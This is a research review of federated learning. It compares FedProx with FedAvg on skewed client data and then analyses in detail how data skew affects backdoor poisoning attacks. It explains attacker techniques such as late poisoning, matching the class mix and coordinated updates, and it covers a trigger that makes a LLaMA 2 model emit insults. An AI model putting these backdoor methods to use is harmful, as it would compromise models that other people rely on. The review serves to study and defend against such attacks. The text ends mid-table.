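FedProx had the lowest mean perplexity in 34 of the 36 columns of results. The columns overlap because they average the same 72 configurations along four different factors, with three measures for each. The count therefore overstates the number of separate wins, and the size of the gain is more informative. The table gives perplexity on validation text over the last ten of 50 rounds and includes the drift-correcting method SCAFFOLD for comparison.

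| Validation perplexity | Same mix on every client | 70% of each client's text from its own domain | One domain per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 45.4 | 45.8 | 60.7 |
| FedProx | 36.9 | 36.5 | 40.2 |
| SCAFFOLD | 46.9 | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| FedProx compared with FedAvg | −19% | −20% | −34% |

FedDyn, at 40.0, is the only method close to FedProx in the last column. It uses the same kind of penalty as FedProx and adds a correction that each client carries over from earlier rounds.

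The largest gain in accuracy comes from Gad, Fadlullah and Fouda (2025), in *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems*. They trained a classifier to recognise types of cyberattack in network traffic from household and industrial devices. Each of seven clients held one category of attack, and normal traffic was spread over all seven. After 100 rounds of ten epochs each, FedAvg reached 28.88% accuracy, while FedProx reached 58.46% at μ = 0.01 and 71.88% at μ = 0.04.

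Several details make these numbers hard to rely on. The description of the set-up lists μ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, ten times those in the results. SCAFFOLD is reported to have only 18.78% accuracy but minimal loss, which is impossible for one model on the same test data. When a classifier picks the wrong class, it has given the true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that example is at least 0.69. A classifier that is wrong 81% of the time therefore has an average loss of at least 0.56. With IID data, SCAFFOLD's loss was constantly zero, which Gad and colleagues say needs investigation. An error in the SCAFFOLD code would not invalidate the FedProx result, but it would suggest that nobody had checked or tuned the baselines closely.

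### NIID-Bench

The broadest comparison is NIID-Bench, which Li, Diao and colleagues built to study data silos. It covers nine datasets, split to produce label, feature or quantity skew. All ten clients (four on one small artificial dataset) train for ten epochs in each of 50 rounds. There are no slow clients, so a difference between FedAvg and FedProx can come only from the penalty. Li, Diao and colleagues tried μ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and reported the best result for each case.

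The table gives accuracy for FedAvg and then FedProx, in per cent, on four image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the mean difference across the four datasets, in percentage points.

| Split | Digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 99.1 / 99.1 | 89.6 / 89.5 | 88.5 / 88.5 | 70.4 / 70.2 | −0.1 |
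| Quantity skew | 99.2 / 99.2 | 89.4 / 89.7 | 88.3 / 88.4 | 72.0 / 71.2 | −0.1 |
| Feature skew (added noise) | 99.1 / 99.1 | 89.1 / 89.0 | 88.1 / 88.1 | 68.9 / 69.3 | +0.1 |
| Label skew, Dirichlet 0.5 | 98.9 / 98.9 | 88.1 / 88.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 | 68.2 / 67.9 | +0.1 |
| Three classes per client | 98.0 / 97.9 | 80.7 / 82.5 | 82.0 / 82.1 | 58.3 / 57.1 | +0.2 |
| Two classes per client | 97.0 / 96.4 | 77.3 / 74.9 | 80.2 / 79.3 | 49.8 / 50.7 | −0.8 |
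| One class per client | 29.8 / 40.9 | 11.2 / 28.9 | 11.1 / 19.6 | 10.0 / 12.3 | +9.9 |

Under quantity skew and feature skew, FedAvg loses almost no accuracy, so FedProx has little to recover. The row for two classes per client is a better test. There, FedAvg loses 20.6 points on CIFAR-10 compared with IID data, and FedProx regains 0.9. That gain may be chance, because accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points between repeated runs and the FedProx figure is the best of four settings, each averaged over three runs. Even if the penalty had no effect, the best of four such averages would tend to beat FedAvg by 1 to 2 points.

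FedProx clearly helps only when each client has one class. Its gain of 17.7 points on clothing is several times the variation between runs. The gain of 11 points on digits is uncertain because accuracy varies so much between runs, by 23 points for FedProx. The models are still poor even with these gains. FedProx reaches 28.9% accuracy on clothing, compared with 89.6% for FedAvg on IID data, and 12.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

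FedProx had mixed results on the three two-class tabular datasets. With a Dirichlet split, it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 70.3% on a dataset of news texts (rcv1), although the FedProx runs differed by 13 points. It lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 70.9% on a dataset of forest types (covtype). On census data (adult), it gained 2.6 points under quantity skew, but it also gained 2.2 points with IID data, so skew can explain little of that gain.

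Li, Diao and colleagues conclude that none of the four algorithms they tested was the most accurate in every setting. FedProx ranked first more often than any other under label skew and quantity skew, but its lead was often a fraction of a percentage point. They add that its training curves are usually close to FedAvg's because the best penalty weight μ was always small. With two classes per client on CIFAR-10, all four algorithms, including FedProx, lost much of their accuracy when local training increased from 10 to 80 epochs.

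### Slow clients, penalty strength and tuning

The slow clients account for part of the disagreement. With 90% slow clients, FedAvg in the original experiments used one client's model per round, while FedProx averaged ten. On the digits, FedAvg's new shared model therefore came from a single client that had just trained for 20 epochs on two digits. FedProx also trained for about 115 local epochs per round across its ten clients, compared with 20 for FedAvg. Some of the 22 points must come from this difference, but the averaged figure does not show how many. A FedAvg server could remove the difference by accepting unfinished work. NIID-Bench has no slow clients, so it does not measure this benefit.

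Flower's *FedProx*, a public reimplementation of the digits experiment, lets readers measure the effect of including slow clients separately from the effect of the proximal term, whose weight is μ. For each share of slow clients, it runs FedAvg without them, then FedProx with them at μ = 0 and at μ = 2.

A poor choice of μ probably does not explain the small differences between FedProx and FedAvg in NIID-Bench. On CIFAR-10, each client took about 790 steps per round at a learning rate of 0.01, with momentum that makes steps roughly ten times as long. If the gradient were constant, the four values of μ tested would shorten updates to about 96%, 69%, 13% and 1% of their FedAvg length. The search therefore ranged from a negligible penalty to one that almost stops the local model from moving, and accuracy was best near the weak end of that range.

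In the original FedProx experiments, by contrast, the best μ was 1, the largest value tried, on three of the five datasets. For an average client in the digits experiment, with about 120 steps at a learning rate of 0.03, μ = 1 shortens the update to about 27% of its length under FedAvg. With 20 epochs per round, FedAvg's updates were evidently too large. Li, Sahu and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for FedAvg with one epoch per round, then kept it for 20. A lower learning rate or fewer epochs might have given FedAvg some of the same benefit. They accept that tuning the number of epochs helps, but argue that one number rarely suits devices of different speeds.

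FedProx had an extra setting to tune in all four comparisons. Its gain when the clients' data are alike is one way to judge how much this matters. There is little drift to correct in that case, so a large gain suggests that FedAvg was poorly tuned or that the penalty helps for some other reason.

| Study | Values of μ tried | FedAvg's learning rate | FedProx's gain, similar client data | FedProx's gain, differing client data |
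|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Sahu and colleagues | 4 | tuned at 1 epoch, used at 20 | none, sometimes slower | 22 points, with 90% slow clients |
| Li, Diao and colleagues (images) | 4 | best of 3 values | −0.1 points | −0.8 to +9.9 points |
| Piaseczny and colleagues | 5 | one fixed value | 19% lower perplexity | 34% lower perplexity |
| Gad and colleagues | 3 | one starting value | 7 points | 43 points |

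The two most recent studies both show a sizeable gain from FedProx when clients hold similar data. In the study of attack traffic, FedAvg peaked at 86.33% with IID data and FedProx at 93.29%. The gain was much larger, at 43 points, when each client held one attack category. This agrees in direction with NIID-Bench, where FedProx clearly helped only when each client held one class. But FedAvg was a weak baseline in the attack-traffic study, 7 points behind FedProx even on IID data, and some of the 43 points may reflect that weakness.

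For the language models, Piaseczny and colleagues chose the best μ for each configuration by the same validation perplexity they report. This selection cannot explain much of the gain, because in a further test with μ fixed at 0.001, FedProx still had 22% to 24% lower perplexity than FedAvg with 4, 8, 16 or 32 clients. Less overfitting cannot fully explain the gain either, because FedProx also lowered perplexity on the training text, from 75.4 to 69.0 when all clients had the same mix.

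A learning rate that was too high for FedAvg would fit both observations, since FedProx's penalty shortens updates much as a lower rate would. It would also fit the fact that FedProx's advantage over FedAvg stayed between 24% and 27% as local steps increased from 64 to 256 per round. Drift grows with the number of local steps, so a method that works by limiting drift should gain more when local training is longer. SCAFFOLD's advantage over FedAvg did grow over the same range, from 4.5% to 10%.

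Even so, part of FedProx's gain does depend on the differences between clients. Moving from the same data mix on every client to one domain per client raised FedAvg's perplexity by 15.3 and FedProx's by only 3.3. By this measure, FedProx avoids almost four fifths of the harm from differing data, which is the best evidence in these studies that the penalty can recover what FedAvg loses. The comparison slightly favors FedProx, which could use a different μ for each level of difference while FedAvg kept the same learning rate throughout. If that rate was too high, it would also have worsened FedAvg's drift, and a lower one might have closed some of the gap.

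## The case that differing client data weaken backdoors

The server averages a malicious client's update with all the others, so if differing data make the averaged model worse at its ordinary task, they may also make it worse at the attacker's task. The main evidence is *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021), which found that backdoors became less successful and less predictable as client data became more skewed, but then showed that an attacker can recover much of the loss. Some later experiments also measured a drop in backdoor success, in one case of 82 percentage points. In others, such as those in *FedGraph* (2026) and *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), skew helped the attacker.

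### Why skew might hinder an attacker

A backdoor works when the model treats the trigger as strong evidence for the target class. Zawad and colleagues suggest that skewed data weaken backdoors because each client's model overfits to the few classes it sees. A model trained mostly on cats, for example, responds very strongly to the features that distinguish cats. Compared with such exaggerated features, the trigger may have no more effect than noise. They inferred this explanation from attack success rates and did not test it by examining what the models had learned.

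A malicious client may also lack the images it needs. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the attacker's only client holds nothing but dogs. The client can train the model to classify dogs with the trigger as birds, but it has no trucks or ships to train on. ASR counts triggered images from all nine other classes, so a backdoor that worked on every dog but no other class would have an ASR of 1/9, or about 11%. This is the worst case for the attacker, because the trigger may also work on classes that the client never saw.

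Some attacks need images of the target class as well, because they train the model to represent triggered images much as it represents real images of that class. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack and identifies the shortage of target-class images as the main challenge that non-IID data pose for an attacker. If each client has 500 images and its class proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α for each of ten classes, the chance that a client has no images of a given class is about 2% at α = 1, 9% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.1.

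Even a malicious client with suitable images trains its backdoor into a model that is drifting towards that client's data. The honest clients' models drift elsewhere, so a backdoor that works in the malicious client's model may not work in the averaged model. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), a defence paper, adds that later rounds easily overwrite a backdoor learned from unrepresentative data. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a trigger optimised for the current shared model often stops working as clients with differing data pull that model in conflicting directions.

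Personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own classifier, is an extreme example. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) describes how these classifiers diverge as skew grows, which makes it harder for the attacker to predict how other clients' models will respond to the trigger. At α = 0.1, the paper's own attack had an ASR of 46.8% on handwritten digits and 18.3% on CIFAR-10, and the attacks it was compared with did worse. FedAvg gives every client the same complete model, so skew could well weaken backdoors less there.

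### Zawad and colleagues' experiments

Zawad and colleagues used two image datasets and a set of tweets labelled as positive or negative.

| Dataset | Classes | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 62 | 179 | 17 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 200 | 20 | 500 |
| Tweets (Sent140) | 2 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

Half of the clients in each round were malicious, and they added the trigger to half of the examples in every batch, so about a quarter of the examples in a round carried it. This attacker is far stronger than those in most other work. The attack was a distributed backdoor, in which each malicious client plants only a fragment of the trigger.

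To control the skew, they limited how many classes a client could hold, and expressed the limit as a Heterogeneity Index:

HI = 1 − (c − 1)/(C − 1),

where c is the largest number of classes that a client may hold and C is the number of classes in the dataset. For CIFAR-10, a limit of four classes gives 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67, and a limit of two gives 0.89. The index is 0 when clients may hold every class and 1 when each holds a single class. It ignores the proportions of the classes, so clients with 95% dogs and a few images of everything else would still score 0. For the tweets, which have only two classes, the formula allows no values other than 0 and 1.

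Zawad and colleagues ran the attack ten times at each level of the index, with a different class mix on the malicious clients each time. As the index rose, median ASR fell and the ten results varied more. They describe the fall as sharp but show it only in box plots, without printed values. The same trends appeared when they created the skew by drawing each client's data from a Gaussian distribution instead. Enlarging the clients' updates five- or tenfold raised ASR only slightly and lowered clean accuracy.

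Lower clean accuracy on its own raises ASR slightly, so it does not explain the fall in ASR. Slow training could contribute, because FedAvg learns the ordinary task more slowly when client data differ, and it has to learn the backdoor through the same averaging in the same number of rounds.

To study the spread between runs, Zawad and colleagues kept the honest clients' data fixed and gave the malicious clients 25 different class mixes. ASR, averaged over 20 rounds of attack, varied considerably between mixes. When they also varied the number of malicious clients and the total number of poisoned examples, increasing either one did not reliably raise ASR. Two other attacks on the image datasets gave the same irregular results. Zawad and colleagues conclude that the malicious clients' class mix matters more than their number.

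This conclusion may not hold for smaller attacks. Half of the clients were already malicious in the basic set-up, so adding more might make little difference, and a large effect of the class mix could hide a smaller effect of the number of malicious clients. That number clearly matters when the attacker starts with a single client. In Qin and colleagues' tests on mildly skewed CIFAR-10 data, going from one malicious client to ten raised the ASR of the Neurotoxin attack from 0.8% to 63.5%. Zhu and colleagues also found that ASR generally rose as malicious clients increased from one to five.

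### How an attacker recovers the loss

In the experiments on skew, the malicious clients spread their poisoned examples evenly over local training. Zawad and colleagues used the handwritten characters to compare this with concentrating the same amount of poisoning early, midway or late. Late poisoning gave the highest ASR. They explain that training on ordinary examples undoes what a model learned from earlier poisoned ones, and late poisoning leaves little time for this.

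The advantage of late poisoning over even poisoning grew with the Heterogeneity Index, so skew protected the model much less against an attacker who poisoned late. An attacker needed few poisoned examples. In one test, they made up only 0.2% of the training data, about a tenth of the share in earlier work.

In a test of a possible defence, the server used its own representative data, equal in size to 10% of the whole dataset, to train each returned model further before averaging. This lowered the ASR of late poisoning from 76% to 26% on CIFAR-10, from 96% to 21% on the characters and from 100% to 36% on the tweets. The defence resembles Zhao and colleagues' use of shared images to restore clean accuracy, and it has the same drawback.

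An attacker can also recover the loss by using malicious data that resemble the data of all clients together. Zawad and colleagues measured the resemblance by the chi-squared distance,

χ² = Σ (O_i − E_i)² / E_i,

where E_i is the frequency of class i in the whole training set and O_i is its frequency in the malicious data. With frequencies written as shares, E_i is 0.1 for every class in CIFAR-10. Malicious data split equally between two classes then have a distance of

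2 × (0.5 − 0.1)²/0.1 + 8 × (0 − 0.1)²/0.1 = 3.2 + 0.8 = 4.

Data split equally among five classes have a distance of 1, and data with the overall mix have a distance of 0.

ASR fell as this distance grew, and attacks with well-matched data could outperform attacks with more poisoned examples. The clearest numbers come from another test of a defence, in which the server misled the attacker about the overall class mix and the attacker built its malicious data to match the false mix. The table gives ASR by the distance between the false and true mixes.

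| Chi-squared distance | Handwritten characters | CIFAR-10 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 18% | 10% |

The mismatches in the table are fairly mild. On CIFAR-10, ASR drops from 84% to 18% at a distance smaller than that of data split equally among five of the ten classes. For the tweets, the backdoor may have failed completely at a distance of 0.7, because with two classes, every wrong answer on a tweet outside the target class counts as a success, and an unattacked model with 90% accuracy could also have an ASR of 10%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Zawad and colleagues also describe a simpler version of the test in which a distance of about 0.8 lowered average ASR only from 80% to 46%.

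These results suggest that, if the limit on classes also applied to malicious clients, some of the original fall in median ASR and much of the wider spread could come from those clients' own data rather than from differences among the honest clients. At an index of 0, every client can hold all the classes, so malicious data can easily match the overall mix. A higher index would have made the malicious data less representative and more variable between runs. An attacker with access to representative data would avoid that part of the fall in ASR.

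Zawad and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity helps the attacker more than the defender, partly because it makes poisoned updates harder to tell from honest ones. Their results still give the defender some advantage. With IID data, a malicious client can infer the overall mix of data from its own, but with skewed data it has to learn the mix some other way.

### Later measurements

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, compared the same attacks on IID and skewed CIFAR-10 data. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and the server capped the size of every update. The attacker controlled one client's update in each of 100 rounds, picked at random from the first 500 of 2,000. Malicious updates made up 2% of all updates in those 500 rounds, a much weaker attack than Zawad and colleagues used.

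They tested a standard attack and a stronger one that accounts for how honest clients are likely to change the model afterwards. The table gives each attack's average ASR between the attacker's last round and the end of training, over five runs, alongside the CIFAR-10 results from the two 2025 papers. Qin and colleagues tested their own attack, DOPA, and an earlier one, A3FL. Both optimise the trigger, but A3FL adapts it to the shared model and DOPA optimises it against several simulated clients with different training histories.

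| Study and attack | ASR with less skew | ASR with more skew | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, standard attack | 59.4% (IID) | 47.6% (α = 1) | −11.9 |
| Wen and colleagues, stronger attack | 80.6% (IID) | 73.8% (α = 1) | −6.9 |
| Qin and colleagues, A3FL | 99.2% (α = 0.9) | 17.0% (α = 0.1) | −82.2 |
| Qin and colleagues, DOPA | 100% (α = 0.9) | 100.0% (α = 0.1) | 0.0 |
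| Zhu and colleagues, SPA | 100% (α = 1,000) | 99.7% (α = 0.5) | −0.3 |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence that skew by itself can weaken a backdoor, because the model, the trigger and the number of attacks stayed the same. Wen and colleagues split the data by the method of Hsu and colleagues, and if they also followed that method's convention for α, their α = 1 means strong skew. In a further test of several values of α, down to 0.25, both attacks became less effective as skew increased, but the stronger one remained more effective.

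Their stronger attack uses the malicious client's own images to predict what honest clients will do. It worked better when the malicious client had more images, and random noise did not adequately replace real images. This fits the idea that unrepresentative data handicap an attacker, though even 100 images were enough for a fairly successful attack.

The fall in A3FL's ASR is by far the largest in the table, but it is less certain. Qin and colleagues made one of 100 clients malicious and attacked for 50 rounds, in which the server would pick that client about five times. At α = 0.1, the mix of classes a single client holds is largely random, and if each client held 500 images, about half of the clients would have none of the target class. Qin and colleagues report one figure for each setting and no spread between runs. Since Zawad and colleagues found that results vary more under strong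 skew, another draw of the malicious client's data might have given a very different ASR.

Skew created with the group-probability split can also weaken backdoors. In CIFAR-10 tests with defences that filter updates, backdoor success declines as q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although a strong attack still works at q = 0.8. Under plain FedAvg, an ordinary patch backdoor succeeds about 98% of the time both with IID data and at q = 0.5 if one malicious client takes part in every round. Such frequent participation apparently offsets the effect of moderate skew.

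The SPA result is also limited, because it covers no skew stronger than α = 0.5. At that level, only about 9% of clients with 500 CIFAR-10 images would have none of the target class, if α applies in full to each class. Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are a harder test of whether scarce target-class images stop the attack. With 100 classes, a client has only five images of each on average, and about 30% of clients would have none of a given class at α = 0.5. ASR was still 99.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their optimised trigger, which resembles the target class closely enough that a few real examples suffice. They varied the skew only for their own attack, so their results do not show how much skew would have weakened the other attacks.

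An ASR close to 100% can also hide a weakened backdoor, because skew can make a model slightly less certain that a triggered image belongs to the target class without changing the predicted label. The stronger attack of Wen and colleagues had an ASR low enough for a drop to show. When the attacker took part in consecutive rounds instead of random ones, the same skew lowered the stronger attack's average ASR after the last attack by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 for the standard attack. A stronger attack is therefore not always less sensitive to skew.

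Skew may also make it harder for several malicious clients to combine their influence. Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last longer, on CIFAR-10. How well the attacks worked depended on whether the malicious clients trained on one shared dataset or on different ones. They explain that when the datasets differ, the malicious updates tend to point in different directions and together alter more of the weights that honest clients also use, so later training by honest clients erases the backdoor more easily. In several earlier attack papers, all malicious clients had the same data, which avoids this problem for the attacker.

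## The case that differing client data strengthen backdoors

Averaging dilutes honest updates as well as malicious ones. When honest clients hold different data, their updates point in different directions and partly cancel, which leaves less to oppose an attacker whose updates all point the same way. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) built an attack around this effect and found that it grew more successful as client data became more skewed.

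Average attack success rate rose by only 3.4 percentage points between nearly IID data and extreme skew. The gain in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* was 4.9 points. *FedGraph* also concludes that skew helps the attacker, but its results table shows the opposite.

### How honest updates cancel

In a simplified example, each update is a vector with two coordinates. The first is movement that improves the model on ordinary inputs, and the second is movement towards the backdoor. Ten clients have equal weight, and every update has a length of 5. Two clients are malicious and send (0, 5).

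If the eight honest clients hold similar data, they might all send (4, −3), because training on correct labels also pushes the model away from the backdoor. They contribute 8 × (4, −3)/10 = (3.2, −2.4) to the average, and the malicious clients contribute 2 × (0, 5)/10 = (0, 1). The averaged update is (3.2, −1.4), which moves the model away from the backdoor.

If the honest clients hold different data, they might instead send

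(5, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3), (3, 4), (3, −4), (0, −5), (−3, −4) and (−4, 3).

Each arrow is as long as before, but together they contribute only (1.2, −0.6). The averaged update is now (1.2, 0.4), so the model moves towards the backdoor even though the malicious clients' updates have not changed.

The attacker's share in the table is the length of the malicious contribution divided by the combined length of the two contributions. In the last row, the malicious clients also train on differing data and send (4, 3) and (−4, 3).

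| Honest updates | Malicious updates | Honest contribution | Malicious contribution | Averaged update | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | (3.2, −2.4) | (0, 1) | (3.2, −1.4) | 20% |
| scatter | agree | (1.2, −0.6) | (0, 1) | (1.2, 0.4) | 43% |
| scatter | scatter | (1.2, −0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (1.2, 0) | 31% |

The malicious clients contribute the same amount in the first two rows. Scatter helps them only by weakening the honest clients' counteracting effect, so its impact on ASR depends on how strongly honest training counteracts the backdoor. If the second coordinate of the honest updates were zero, scatter would raise the attacker's share without moving the model any closer to the backdoor. Backdoors tend to fade after an attack stops, which suggests that honest training usually counteracts them to some degree.

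In the last row, the malicious updates partly cancel too, and the model makes no progress towards the backdoor.

The effect of scatter grows with the number of clients. Suppose n honest updates have equal length, and the average cosine of the angle between two of them is c, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Their sum is then

√(n + n(n − 1)c)

times as long as a single update. With 90 honest clients and 10 malicious ones that agree perfectly, the attacker's share is 10% at c = 1, 25% at c = 0.1 and 51% at c = 0.

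### How many malicious clients an attack needs

Lai and colleagues measured the angles between client updates on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They found that data skew scattered the updates from ordinary data poisoning about as much as it scattered honest updates, because each malicious client trains on its own data. This case corresponds to the last row of the table.

The paper's attack, CollaPois, corresponds to the middle row. The attacker pools the malicious clients' data, trains a single backdoored model in advance and gives it to every malicious client. Every malicious update then points from the current shared model towards this fixed model, whatever data the client holds.

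From this set-up they derive the smallest share of malicious clients that can move the shared model towards the backdoored one in a single round:

malicious share ≥ (2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, in radians, of the angles between the honest updates and the direction of the malicious ones. Each malicious client multiplies its update by a random factor between a and b. A larger mean angle or more variation between angles lowers the required share of malicious clients. Because skew increases both, Lai and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs fewer clients when honest data are more diverse.

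The derivation assumes the worst case, in which every honest update pushes against the attacker with a strength equal to the cosine of its angle. It also assumes that the angles follow a normal distribution and that all updates have the same maximum length. It replaces the cosine of an angle β with 1 − β²/2, which is accurate only for small angles. The next table shows how much this approximation matters when every honest client has the same angle and the factor lies between 0.9 and 1, as in most of the paper's experiments.

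| Angle | Required malicious share, by the formula | Required malicious share, with the exact cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 51% | 51% |
| 30° | 48% | 48% |
| 60° | 32% | 34% |
| 75° | 13% | 21% |
| 80° | 3% | 15% |
| 90° | below zero | 0% |

The required share falls as the angle grows in both columns, so the qualitative claim holds. But the formula reaches zero at 81°, where the exact calculation still requires 14%. Lai and colleagues report that their approximation of the bound was off by 2.23% at α = 0.01 and 0.57% at α = 100. If those figures include the error from approximating the cosine, the angles in their experiments were well below 80° and the bound was far above the 1% of clients that they made malicious. An attack can succeed with fewer malicious clients than a worst-case bound requires, but the bound is then a poor guide to how many the attack needs.

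The theorem also describes rounds with several malicious clients, which were rare in the experiments. One of the two datasets had 5,600 clients, of which 1% were malicious and 1% took part in each round, so a round included 0.56 malicious clients on average and about 57% of rounds included none. The effects of the malicious updates mostly accumulated from one round to the next, because they all moved the global model towards the same model. Differences among the honest updates could still help the attacker, since the other 55 or so updates offset a single malicious one less when they point in different directions.

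### How much skew raised ASR

Lai and colleagues tested the attack on sentiment-labelled tweets spread over those 5,600 clients and on FEMNIST images spread over 3,400. They drew each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution with α between 0.01 and 100. Besides FedAvg, they used two personalised methods, FedDC and MetaFed, which adapt the model to each client. They ran each experiment five times and reported very little variation between runs.

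With 1% of clients malicious, the average ASR of CollaPois was 79.89% at α = 100, 80.00% at α = 1 and 83.33% at α = 0.01. Almost all of the increase came between α = 1 and α = 0.01, where most clients hold little more than a single class. Under MetaFed, ASR fell slightly as α decreased. Lai and colleagues explain that MetaFed spreads knowledge between clients with similar data, and strong skew leaves each client with few similar clients from which to pick up the backdoor.

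Coordination mattered much more than skew. On the tweets, CollaPois had an attack success rate 25.56% higher on average than ordinary data poisoning, which was the best of the three earlier attacks compared.

Before designing CollaPois, Lai and colleagues tested two earlier attacks on the tweets, data poisoning and model replacement, with 0.1% or 1% of clients malicious. In model replacement, a malicious client tries to overwrite the shared model with a backdoored one. ASR changed only modestly for α from 0.01 to 100. For data poisoning, this fits their explanation, because malicious and honest updates scatter together. The result is also evidence against a large effect in either direction, at least for these two attacks on this dataset.

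*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* found a similarly small increase with an attack that was not designed for skewed data. The malicious clients jointly optimise a faint pattern for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that adding the "ship" pattern to an image makes the model classify it as a ship. Thirty of 100 clients were malicious, ten clients took part in each round, and poisoning began at round 200 of 500.

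| | IID | α = 0.5 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.87% | 86.70% | −3.17 |
| Average ASR | 88.83% | 93.69% | +4.86 |
| ASR, "automobile" | 83.80% | 96.84% | +13.04 |
| ASR, "dog" | 79.12% | 90.40% | +11.28 |
| ASR, "aircraft" | 92.41% | 90.52% | −1.89 |

ASR rose for nine of the ten target classes, but "automobile" and "dog" account for half of the average gain. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, lower clean accuracy can explain only about 0.4 points of the average gain.

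However, the gain might arise because skewed data produce a model that these patterns fool more easily, not because the backdoor was planted more successfully. The paper suggests this when it points to less stable training, and the same patterns already had an ASR of 77.39% on a model trained with IID data and no poisoning. An unpoisoned model trained at α = 0.5 would have tested this explanation, but the paper reports an unpoisoned baseline only for IID data. It also tests only one value of α and gives no spread between runs, so the 4.86-point gain could partly be chance.

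The malicious clients in this experiment also had an advantage over an attacker with one or two clients. Thirty clients together hold a fairly representative sample of the data, even when each holds a skewed one. Zawad and colleagues found that representative data made backdoors much more successful.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) reports a larger difference. Its mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was 16.93 points higher at α = 0.1 than at α = 5. However, the server was running the paper's own defence, so the difference may mean that the defence worked less well on skewed data. ASR also had a standard deviation of 17.32 points at α = 0.1, about as large as the difference.

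### Clients that an average hides

An average ASR can hide large differences between clients. Lai and colleagues measured ASR separately on each honest client's test data and sorted the clients into groups by the sum of their clean accuracy and ASR. They then compared each group's class mix with that of the data used to train the backdoored model, with a similarity of 1 meaning a perfect match. The table gives the results on FEMNIST.

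| Honest clients | Similarity to the attacker's data | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.49% |
| Next 24% | 0.91 | 67.11% |
| Next 25% | 0.90 | 58.21% |
| Remaining 50% | 0.85 | 31.60% |

Weighted by group size, these figures average about 47%, but the backdoor almost always works on some clients and works less than a third of the time on half of them. Lai and colleagues also found that ASR varied more as α fell. Skew may therefore affect which clients are vulnerable to a backdoor more than it affects the backdoor's average success.

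The explanation extends the idea of cancellation. An honest client whose data resemble the attacker's sends updates that point in a similar direction to the attacker's, so its training does less to remove the backdoor from its own model. The same pattern appeared in the sentiment data, with smaller gaps between groups.

Some of the spread in ASR comes from the method. The score used to sort the clients included ASR, so the top group was bound to have a higher ASR than the bottom one. The rise in similarity from group to group is better evidence, because similarity was not used to sort the clients.

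The paper's formula for attack success rate (ASR) also counts test inputs that already belong to the target class. A client whose test images nearly all belong to that class would have a high ASR even without a backdoor, and strong skew creates more such clients.

Finally, the formula evaluates each client's own model. Under plain FedAvg, all clients share one final model, so ASR could differ between them only because their test inputs differ.

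### Too few honest clients per class

Skew can also help an attacker by leaving few honest clients to defend a given class. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, give this explanation for their results in a network without a server, where each client averages its own update with its neighbours' updates.

Syros and colleagues compared IID data with Dirichlet splits at α = 10, 1 and 0.1, and averaged three runs. Their standard network has 60 clients that learn to recognise handwritten digits. Three of the clients are malicious and sit at well-connected points. They add the trigger to half of their data and enlarge their updates tenfold. As α fell, clean accuracy rose more slowly and the backdoor became more successful. Syros and colleagues plotted both trends without giving numerical values.

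At α = 0.1, a few clients hold most images of a given digit. Only those clients' updates can strongly reinforce the correct label for that digit, and the enlarged malicious updates outweigh them. This can happen simply because the other honest clients lack images of the digit, even if their updates do not conflict with one another.

Timing may partly explain the effect. In other tests on similar image datasets, backdoor success peaked early, while clean accuracy was still very low, because honest updates had not yet offset the enlarged malicious ones. Skew slows the rise in clean accuracy, so it could prolong this phase. At α = 10, the final ASR was 99%, the same as with IID data, but such mild skew would probably not change much.

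Another experiment in the same paper suggests that non-IID data can instead make backdoors harder to plant. It used CIFAR-10 and 30 clients, with 0.5% of the malicious data poisoned and no enlarged updates. Syros and colleagues used one malicious client for IID data but three for non-IID data to reach a similar ASR. They made this change to set up a test of a defence and did not study it further. The difference suggests that skew helped their attacker on the digits partly because the malicious updates were large enough to exploit the weaker resistance. The comparison cannot establish this, because the dataset and the share of poisoned data also changed.

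### Skewed text lengths in a language model

*FedGraph* studies backdoors in fine-tuning, where an existing large language model is trained further on new examples. All ten clients took part in every round. Four were malicious, and these poisoned half of their data and slightly enlarged their updates. The backdoor made a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model answer with an insult whenever the prompt contained the trigger.

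The paper states that average ASR under FedAvg reached 61.82% at α = 0.1 and concludes that differing data substantially amplify backdoors. However, its table lists 61.82% for α = 0.5. The average at α = 0.1 is 55.85%, the lowest of all.

| Trigger | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 100 | IID |
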